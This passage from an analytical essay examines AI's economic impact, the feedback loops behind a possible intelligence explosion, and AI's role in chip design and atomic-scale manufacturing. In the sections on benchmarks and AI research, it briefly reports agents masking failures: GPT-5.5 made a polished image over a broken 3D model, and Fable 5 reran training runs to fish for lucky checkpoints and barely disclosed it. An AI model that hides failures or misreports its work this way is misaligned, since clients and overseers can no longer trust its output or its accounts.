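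The reviewer also limits output. If checking takes 5 percent of the time the job used to take, the work can go at most 20 times as fast. An employer who keeps the reviewer may be right about the risk and still lose business to a less careful competitor, at least until that competitor makes an expensive mistake.

People can also become more valuable when machines take over part of their work, because the remaining part then limits production. According to Dyos, Tamay Besiroglu, one of Mechanize's founders, told TechCrunch that wages would rise because people would be more valuable "in complementary roles that AI cannot perform". This is hard to reconcile with his essay's claim that a machine can in principle perform any task. If that claim is true, most complementary roles last only until somebody automates them. The exceptions would be jobs where customers want a person. Audiences still watch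 human chess players, although computers have been better for decades.

### From 2.5 to 41.3 percent

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct evidence on whether AI can replace people instead of assisting them. It tests AI agents on 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, most of them collected from freelancers. The average project had taken a professional 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, although half cost $200 or less. The agent receives the same brief and files as the professional. Human evaluators compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

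In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent on the index that Scale AI built with the Center for AI Safety. Scale AI took this as a sign that the immediate effect would be "augmentation" and not mass automation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported in mid-2026 that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic published a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, about twice the scores of its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

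Some of the improvement up to mid-2026 came from how evaluators ran the agents. The evaluators gave the agents bigger budgets and professional software, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. A business could do the same, so this is still progress from a buyer's point of view.

Whether an agent saves a client money depends on both its score and its price. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. Suppose a client has an agent try first, at $150, and hires a freelancer only if it fails. On an average project, for which a freelancer charges $632.60, this saves money if the agent succeeds more than 24 percent of the time. At a 15.8 percent success rate, the client would spend about $683 per project, more than hiring the freelancer immediately. At 41.3 percent, the cost falls to about $521, a saving of 18 percent. On a $200 project, the agent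 would have to succeed more than 75 percent of the time to save money.

These calculations leave out the cost of checking the work and assume that agents always spend the full $150 and do equally well on cheap and expensive projects. But they show that a rising score can be worth almost nothing to a buyer until it passes a threshold, after which every further point saves money. A client who knows which projects agents are good at could start saving much earlier.

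Many buyers don't need the best model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 already isn't worth its price for many tasks, and Anthropic itself recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. As with precision, buyers stop paying for more intelligence when the remaining errors cost less than removing them.

Checking is expensive partly because agents can hide their failures. For one architecture project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an automated judge. The judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9 percent, while the human evaluators gave it 6.25 percent. For now, a client who hires an agent may still need to pay someone who can open the files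 and find the errors.

The index also covers only part of the economy, since Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work and projects that require dealing with people. Their projects come with a complete brief, whereas an employee often has to find out what the boss wants. Epoch AI, a research group that Besiroglu co-founded before Mechanize, tested models on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leading models scored 65 percent on average. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including those two, and found that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

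An AI system that scores 65 percent may save an Epoch employee a lot of time, but Epoch still needs that employee. The evidence in late 2026 therefore fits Barnett and colleagues' short run, in which AI mostly assists workers. Judging by the index, that short run may not last long for well-specified computer work.

### Companies built around people

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative. But they argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They criticise a form of technological determinism in which a superintelligent AI easily overcomes such obstacles.

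Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years. If finding a drug took three years and testing it took seven, instant discovery would only shorten the wait from ten years to seven. Barnett and colleagues described the same bottleneck in the cleaner's room, but here firing the slow worker won't help, because the trials themselves have to change. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to look for ways to change them, and criticize people who defend existing institutions for their own sake.

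Ordinary companies have the same trouble, as Bresnahan found with earlier computer systems. Gwern's *‘tech economics’ directory* attributes this to firms building their processes around humans. Firms that don't redesign those processes end up with software that clicks through screens designed for people. On this account, change can be slow for years and then sudden, because a crisis may force companies to use technology that was already available. New firms can also design their work around AI from the start, and old ones may then have to do the same or close.

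So far the visible effect on employment is small. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, showing that companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. That is about one American job in 1,600. The figure excludes jobs that companies cut because of AI without saying so and jobs they stopped hiring for, and it may include cuts that companies blamed on AI but would have made anyway.

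Kapoor and colleagues' argument is about speed, and Barnett and colleagues already allow for delay, so both could be right. But speed matters to the fourth premise, that those who hold back lose. If a rival needs ten years to reorganise around AI, a cautious firm loses little by waiting two years, just as Beretta could wait decades to adopt new systems of manufacture.

### Who pays if the returns are late?

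Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Spread over ten years, the payments would average about $90 billion a year, a third more than the company's current revenue. Anthropic can make those payments only if it keeps growing quickly, but its growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

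Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts, and also cited $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Even so, its revenue covered 97 percent of its operating expenses. This is good evidence of real demand, because investors were subsidizing little of the product's cost. It is much weaker evidence that demand will grow enough to pay for the commitments.

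Other companies are borrowing to build. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says AI investment has supported global growth, but calls its financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a supplier funds the customer who buys its products, so that trouble at one firm quickly spreads to the other. The Bank estimated that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank warned that these could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

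Investors can lose money even when customers want the product. Suppose two AI companies each have a business worth $30 billion. New data centres would cost each of them $45 billion and raise the value of the whole market from $60 billion to $100 billion. If only one builds, it takes the whole market and ends up with $55 billion, while the other is left with nothing. If both build, they split the $100 billion and have $5 billion each after paying for the data centres. Each is therefore better off building, whether or not the other does. But if construction then costs each company $10 billion more than planned, both lose money, even though customers value the product more than before.

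Competition can therefore produce too much investment as well as too little, so the size of the AI boom doesn't prove that the technology is worth what companies are spending on it. A crash would probably slow progress by making it harder to raise money for new models, but it wouldn't prove the technology worthless, because employers could keep using existing models as long as they were worth the cost of running. Stronger evidence against the second premise would be customers giving up AI when suppliers raised prices enough to cover their full costs.

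## Do AI and computer hardware speed up each other's progress?

Some of the money that AI companies spend on data centres reaches chipmakers, who can use it to develop better chips, and better chips can run better AI. If AI also helps design those chips, each technology helps improve the other. This is the clearest current case of the third premise, that finer manufacturing and machine intelligence make each other cheaper. But a feedback loop can run at a steady pace or die out, so its existence doesn't show that progress will accelerate.

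### Four loops and their delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better ways to train and run AI. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as TSMC, ASML and Nvidia, so that each chip computes more. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the materials. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a financial loop, in which more capable AI earns more money and its developers spend it on more computing.

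| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves AI software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | Under way, but people still do much of the research |
| AI improves chip technology | Months to change the factories, about a year to replace the stock of chips | 65% | Under way in parts of chip design |
| AI and robots build chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | Projected |
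| AI revenue pays for chips | Months to buy existing kinds, years to develop finer ones | No estimate | Under way |

The percentages are Davidson and colleagues' own rough judgments from March 2025. The researchers assumed that AI had already taken over the work in question, and they left out regulation and war.

The slowest of the three loops, in which robots build more robots and factories, is the most likely to keep accelerating. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and if the robots also improve along the way, the next doubling is quicker. The software loop can start soonest, but it is the most likely to stall because researchers may run out of good ideas.

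In the chip technology loop, AI can improve computers fairly quickly by redesigning chips for existing equipment, but much more slowly by making the equipment more precise. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, although it might take a year to print as many chips as already exist. Davidson and colleagues note that ASML's research takes much longer to improve chips, because somebody has to build and install the new machines.

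### When does a loop accelerate?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may only hold steady or may slow down, even as the machines get better.

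Economists use a simple growth model to work out which of these happens. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and R the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra research, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time only if λ is bigger than β, or in other words if

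r = λ/β > 1

With β = 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−λ) times as long as the one before. That is 13 percent less time if λ = 1.2 and 23 percent more if λ = 0.7.

If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) take just under six years at λ = 1.2, ten years at λ = 1 and thirty years at λ = 0.7. At λ = 1.2, the model produces infinitely many doublings within eight years. Real software would hit a limit before that. Davidson and colleagues guess, with large uncertainty, that the limit is about a trillion times today's efficiency.

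The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. Economists usually assume that λ is no more than 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only 7 percent less time than the last.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from history by counting how many times efficiency doubled for each doubling of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the computing needed for a fixed task has been falling about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at the leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. That gives an r of 1.07. Tadepalli also collected other estimates, including the one Davidson and colleagues use.

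| What the estimate is based on | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli's estimate for AI software | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, the estimate Davidson and colleagues use | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, a later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed some of the earlier work and concluded that software progress might be able to sustain an explosion, but that the evidence didn't settle the question.

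These estimates also depend on what counts as research effort. During these years, AI companies hired more people and also bought far more chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If research effort had grown that fast, Tadepalli's efficiency figure would give an r of only 0.77, and progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow.

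Hardware looks better on this measure. Davidson and colleagues report that each doubling of research inputs has brought about five doublings in the computing a dollar buys. The figures in Equitable Growth's reply to Bloom fit this well. Chip density doubled about 25 times while the number of researchers needed for a doubling rose 25-fold, or 4.6 doublings, so r would be about 5.4. Ideas for better chips did get harder to find, but chips improved much faster than the difficulty grew. Progress didn't explode because better chips didn't produce more chip researchers, so companies had to hire them.

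Acceleration looks much less likely for the economy as a whole. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which makes r about 0.3, too low to pass the test for acceleration. Even so, it calculates that a big enough surge in research effort when AI first joins in could bring more than 300 years of ordinary technological progress in a decade.

### The fifth that won't speed up

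All this assumes that AI does the whole job. Suppose a fifth of AI research still needs people and can't be sped up. Making the rest 10 times as fast then makes the whole 3.6 times as fast, by the same formula as for the cleaner's room. Making the rest 100 times as fast raises the overall speedup to 4.8, and no further improvement can raise it above five.

Growth economists call this the Baumol effect. As some tasks get cheap, the remaining ones make up a growing share of the cost and limit the overall rate of progress. Philippe Aghion and colleagues, whose model Tadepalli adapts, therefore stressed that explosive growth requires full automation.

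The limit of five is the strictest case, because it assumes that nothing can stand in for the human work. A laboratory short of people to interpret ambiguous results might run more experiments until the answer is obvious. Economists measure this flexibility with σ, the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when tasks can't replace each other at all. If people must do a share h of the tasks and computing power is unlimited, the limit in Tadepalli's model is

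(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

With h = 0.2 and σ = 0, that is five. At Tadepalli's preferred value of σ = 0.61, it is 62, and at the top of the range, 0.83, it is about 13,000. Nobody knows σ for AI research well enough to say which of these is closest.

The human share of the work can also shrink. Tadepalli estimates how fast by tracking the length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. A human share of one fifth would fall to 8 percent after one doubling and about 3 percent after two. Some of this progress came from bigger computers, though, and that part would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing.

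An explosion in this model requires the human share to shrink quickly enough and r to be above 1. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. A low r was the more common obstacle, since AI can't do much with the tasks it has learned unless the same chips can run more and more copies of it. Tadepalli warns against treating 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to support such an estimate.

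The model also leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might not make progress much faster than a thousand. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

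### How good is AI at AI research?

One way to cope with a shortage of chips is to waste fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can do this, using eight open-ended problems such as choosing training data for a small language model. The AI under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI always wrote the code. Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours. At least two of 24 human experts tried each problem under the same rules, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the AI with the best of them.

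The AI's multiplier is the expert's chip time divided by the chip time the AI needed to reach the same score. If the expert used 20 hours and the AI used 10, the multiplier was 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

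The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can be true if scores level off during an attempt, because a slightly better researcher then finishes only slightly ahead but passes the expert's final score much earlier. The faster trend matters more to a company that wants the same results from fewer chips, and the slower one to a company that wants results nobody has achieved.

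Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. They had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found no component that wasn't already in the literature. A check of about 1,600 experiments from the best attempts found none either. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so the lack of them may reflect the 40-hour problems as much as the AI. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tested roughly halved, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

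*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that required a new idea. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after a correction for how much its own method slowed training, or 35 percent on a more generous reading. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

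Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. A company that used such agents would need people to check everything, so people would again limit how fast the work could go. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, still did not match the published method, even though it was probably in their training data.

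In a different test, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

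These results are fairly consistent with each other. AI is already better than most experts at improving a number that it can check quickly, and much worse at finding a new method or recognising when its own work isn't good enough. Whether the strength or the weakness matters more depends on how much AI progress comes from each kind of work. If tuning and recombining known methods were half of a laboratory's work, doing that half 2.3 times as fast would speed up the whole by 39 percent.

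Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole loop at once, using Epoch AI's index of general AI capability. They estimated that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they put the actual gain at about 9 percent and rising. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated that choosing experiments better could make progress self-sustaining in a fully automated laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to people, better choices often wouldn't be enough, and they never would be if experiments also took more than about 30 percent of the spending.

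The software loop is real, but the best estimate in September 2026 was that it couldn't sustain itself. That may change quickly. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

### Savings on existing chips

AI has also made existing computers do more. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and the highest-scoring changes become the starting point for the next round. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing worldwide. It also made one of the basic calculations in training Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent.

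The bottleneck again explains the gap between 23 percent and 1 percent, since that calculation is only a small part of training. Still, this is a complete feedback loop, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and helped make training them cheaper.

OpenAI has reported bigger savings. According to *OpenAI公布GPT-5.6自进化秘籍！翁荔被曝回归* (程, 2026), the company used GPT-5.6 Sol to improve the low-level programs that run its models on chips, which cut the cost of serving them by 20 percent. *Research Agents Miss the Research* (High Learning Rate, 2026) adds that the work sped up the models' output by more than 15 percent. A 20 percent cut lets the same chips serve 25 percent more requests, and three such cuts would roughly halve the cost.

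But savings like this are limited. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a program already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, it can improve at most twofold. They expect AI to produce "growth spurts", in which the easily optimised parts of AI development improve quickly until the other parts limit further progress.

### A dispute over chip layouts

AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips by removing unnecessary bits. This belongs to the chip technology loop because the same factory can make a better chip without more precise manufacturing.

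The best-known example of AI in chip design is more controversial. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described an AI system that decides where to put the large blocks of a chip. The system took less than six hours to do work that could take engineers months, and the team judged its layouts at least as good as the engineers' in power use, speed and area.

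Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce the method on publicly available designs in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), and found that simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, usually did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had skipped the essential step of first training the system on other chips, and had given it far less computing power.

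Google has used the system for several generations of its chips, so it evidently works well enough for production. It's unclear whether it beats the best conventional tools, because outsiders can't run those tools on Google's private designs. Layout is also only one step in designing a chip. The evidence for the chip technology loop is therefore mostly useful improvements to particular steps, and nobody has shown that they add up to faster progress in chips overall.

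None of these cases involves finer manufacturing either. Clever design can improve chips without finer features, as Moore found, and AI has so far helped mainly with design. That supports the half of the third premise in which better machine intelligence gives better computers. It does much less for the half in which it gives finer control of matter. (AI's contribution to chemistry and protein design is a separate matter.)

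### Factories that build factories

The chip production loop needs robots that can do physical work in construction, mining and manufacturing. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar extend this loop to the whole economy, with robot factories that build more and better robot factories. They call the piece a rough research note and say they are less confident in its conclusions.

According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, an industrial explosion would probably start later than a software explosion and go more slowly. A company that trains a powerful AI can run millions of copies straight away, whereas the paper says it would take years to make millions of robots, even with a perfect design. It also estimates that robot technology is improving more slowly, doubling in efficiency perhaps every one to four years, while AI software doubles every year or less.

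Before factories are fully automatic, AI could direct human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that an automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, compared with once every few decades now. The estimate is based on US government tables of what each industry buys from the others.

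At that rate, output would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. But the estimate starts from an economy that has already automated physical work, and the best robots in late 2026 are still slow and unreliable. A chip factory would also be a very hard first project for them, because it depends on machines that only ASML can supply, and those machines depend on hundreds of specialised parts. If robots could build everything except those machines, ASML's output would limit how fast they could build chip factories, just as the fifth of the work done by humans limits the speed of research.

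### Nvidia's customers

The financial loop is the easiest to see. As a company's AI improves and its revenue grows, it can buy more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues call this loop "self-evidently already occurring" within individual companies. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue as $115.8 billion, about twice the figure a year earlier, with about 93 percent coming from data centres. In early 2025, Davidson and colleagues found that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips was already doubling about every 12 months.

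A lack of money can stall this loop, just as a lack of ideas can stall the others. Suppose a company doubles its chips and its revenue rises by only 60 percent. If it spends the same share of revenue on chips as before, the next doubling takes 25 percent longer to pay for than the last. If a dollar also buys 40 percent more computing by then, the next doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last. Cheaper chips can therefore keep the loop going even when revenue grows more slowly than computing.

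AI has also earned less of this money than Nvidia's sales suggest. Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter was $17 billion, about a seventh of Nvidia's. Cloud companies pay for many of the chips with money from their other businesses or by borrowing. If the AI revenue they expect doesn't arrive, the loop will reverse and they will buy fewer chips.

Much of the money also doesn't reach the factories. Nvidia reported a net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter, more than half its revenue. The rest of the revenue has to cover its research and pay the companies that make its chips and memory, which then decide how much to spend on lithography. TSMC, for example, is prioritizing bigger packages and stacked chips over High-NA machines.

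## Has AI brought molecular manufacturing closer?

AI has so far improved computers mainly through better designs and better programs, neither of which needs finer control of matter. But in *Engines of Creation*, Drexler forecast that computers able to do engineering work would also help people build the first assemblers sooner. He thought the change that followed would be more abrupt as well, because the computers would have designed the assemblers' products before any assembler existed.

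### Designs waiting for a machine

Drexler called this "design-ahead". He thought it was possible because an engineer doesn't need exact knowledge. The designer of a suspension bridge can be unsure of both the stress in a cable and the stress that would break it, as long as the first is certainly below the second. With similar safety margins and some backup designs, engineers could design molecular machines on a computer and expect many of them to work when first built. Companies and countries would have reason to start early, since those with designs ready would gain the most from the first assembler.

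Suppose that without automated engineering, the first assembler would arrive in 20 years, and engineers would then need ten more to design a good range of products for it. The products would appear gradually between years 20 and 30. If automated engineering brings the assembler forward to year 15 and finishes the designs by then, all the products could appear that year. Drexler wrote that years of quiet design work might turn into hardware with "unprecedented suddenness".

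He also described ways molecular manufacturing could advance AI. Molecular machines could build computers smaller than a synapse (the junction between two brain cells) and a million times faster. They could also help people copy the brain's neural structures in faster hardware.

Machine intelligence has advanced without molecular manufacturing. The models of 2026 run on chips that manufacturers print with light. The AI half of the argument therefore doesn't depend on molecular manufacturing, and if the two are going to speed each other up, AI will have to help first.

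Design-ahead also depends on calculations that engineers can trust. In 1986 they had none for proteins, which Drexler wanted to use as his first machine parts.

### The folding problem

A protein's chain of amino acids, often hundreds of them, folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Contrary Research gives mechanical examples, such as muscle proteins that pull, collagen that acts as a cable, and enzymes that hold molecules in place like clamps. In a 1981 paper, five years before *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed designed proteins as a starting point for molecular manufacturing.

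Cells would do the manufacturing. According to figures quoted by Contrary Research, a human ribosome adds about two amino acids a second, while a tabletop machine takes 2.5 minutes to add one. At those rates, a protein with 500 amino acids would take the ribosome about four minutes and the machine about 21 hours.

The difficulty was knowing which protein to make. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. The forces that fold a chain are weak, and each chain could plausibly fold in a huge number of ways. Drexler pointed out in 1986 that designing a protein should be easier than predicting the shape of a natural one, because a designer can choose a chain that folds predictably. But at the time, biochemists had designed such chains only up to a few dozen amino acids long.

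AI has removed much of this difficulty. AlphaFold, which DeepMind released in 2018 and greatly improved in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. It was trained on proteins whose shapes researchers had already measured. Other models work in the opposite direction. A designer specifies a feature, such as a pocket that fits a certain molecule, and a diffusion model starts with a random arrangement and adjusts it step by step until it resembles a protein with that feature. Another program generates sequences that might fold into that shape, and a structure predictor checks them. The laboratory then has to make only the most promising ones.

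This is design-ahead on a small scale, and it has produced useful proteins. Contrary Research reported that by 2023 a few enzymes designed by AI worked better than natural ones, but it still thought that general manufacturing at the atomic scale was at least decades away.

AI has made it much easier to design proteins as machine parts, but has done less to show that a machine made from them would work. A good part has to do more than fold correctly. An enzyme also has to hold the reacting molecules in the right positions while their bonds change, and a motor has to go through a series of shapes in the right order. A program that predicts one stable shape gives only limited help with either. Something like Drexler's molecular printer would also need many such proteins to fit together and keep working together.

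### An AI at the microscope

The other main route uses scanning tunnelling microscopes, which Zyvex uses to remove hydrogen atoms from silicon. Operating one takes a lot of skill. The needle has to pass very close to the surface, and if its tip changes shape, the operator may need hours to restore it. Researchers have used AI to move molecules and to repair tips.

*Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes a program from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that arranges carbon monoxide molecules on cold copper. One part finds the molecules in an image and assigns each one to a target. A second part chooses the voltage, current and speed for dragging them. The second part learned these settings by reinforcement learning, trying different actions and getting a score for each. Moving a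 molecule part of the way earned up to 10 points, and getting it to the target earned 100.

The program's largest structure was a lattice of 37 molecules. For a smaller structure, a molecule counted as "at the target" if it was within 0.3 nanometres of it, three times the error that *Nanosystems* allowed. Sometimes the tip changed and molecules began to move the wrong way, so a person had to stop the program and repair the tip. Narasimha and colleagues therefore called the process semi-automated. The molecules also don't bond to one another, so the result is a pattern on a surface and couldn't serve as a machine part.

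A year later, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) used language models to repair the tip of a microscope at Boston College, as described in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*. The job is hard because the operator can't see the end of the tip and has to judge it from the images it produces. Operators usually press the tip into the surface or send a voltage pulse through it, but either can make the tip worse. In one run, the AI sent two identical pulses. The first turned the tip into a useless cluster and the second sharpened it.

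A human expert first taught the AI the procedure. GPT-5.6 Sol then restored a deliberately damaged tip in 71 minutes without further help. Claude Opus 5 restored a different tip in 116 minutes, even though the motor that moved the tip across the sample had jammed. The researchers had told the model about the jam. An expert checked both results. A weaker model, GPT-5.4 mini, failed when given the same instructions as Opus 5.

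The AI did worse when something unexpected went wrong. When the researchers secretly gave it a bent tip, it noticed that the current was rising in odd places, but never worked out why. The human who took over couldn't get a good image either. In another run, the AI spent 222 minutes without finding a clean area and recommended replacing the tip. A person rotated the sample holder by 120 degrees, and the AI then finished in 29 minutes. The AI couldn't have rotated the holder itself, because the holder had no software control.

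These failures are partly due to equipment, and a better microscope might prevent some of them. According to the *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025), more stable tips should reduce the burden on the human or machine operator. Giving language models less to do may also help. *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control* (2026) describes their reasoning as unreliable for numerical and low-level spatial tasks, so it uses ordinary algorithms for those and an AI agent for planning.

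An AI that can maintain a microscope's tip saves an expert's time and could keep the microscope running overnight. But it doesn't make the microscope place atoms any faster, and speed was Zyvex's biggest problem.

### Eighteen carbon atoms

The best recent evidence that machines can build with atoms comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Merkle and Freitas. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

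Their microscope holds a flat-topped silicon chip above a surface dotted with upright molecules, whereas the usual design holds a sharp needle above a flat surface. Each molecule acts both as a needle for imaging the chip and as a tool that carries two carbon atoms. The operator removes two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a reactive spot, and uses a voltage to remove the iodine atom that caps the tool. The operator then turns the voltage off, pushes the chip and tool together, and pulls them apart. If all goes well, the carbon stays on the chip.

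The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. The researchers also added a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms. They measured how often each step worked while building two such chains side by side.

| Step | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place the first pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
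| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying the four rates gives a 70 percent chance of completing the eight-atom pattern without a mistake. This weakens Smalley's claim that such reactions would usually go wrong. But a factory would need a far lower error rate. Drexler's 1986 design for a machine that could copy itself contained about a billion atoms. A tool placing them two at a time would need an error rate below about one in 700 million to have a 50 percent chance of making no mistakes.

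That standard is stricter than necessary. Drexler expected his products to have a few misplaced atoms, and a machine could make many more errors than that if it could find and correct them. The same company has made a small start on correction. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, report that they could use another tool to pick off a stray silicon atom left on the surface.

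They also found that changing one atom in a tool can greatly change what it does. On bare silicon, the original tool left its carbon behind in only 54 percent of attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Blue and colleagues replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which forms a stronger bond, and expected the new version to favour removing silicon. It removed silicon in all 163 attempts, though the true failure rate could still be about 2 percent. They used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence.

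This prediction succeeded, but others were harder. For the carbon to stay on the chip, its bond to the tool has to break before its bond to the chip. Cowie and colleagues calculated energies of 5.200 electronvolts for the tool bond and 5.139 for the chip bond, so the chip bond appeared slightly weaker. In the experiments, however, the tool bond nearly always broke. A fuller simulation of the whole movement did give the right product, but an engineer relying on the bond energies alone might have rejected a tool that works. This is a problem for anyone hoping to design a whole factory in advance.

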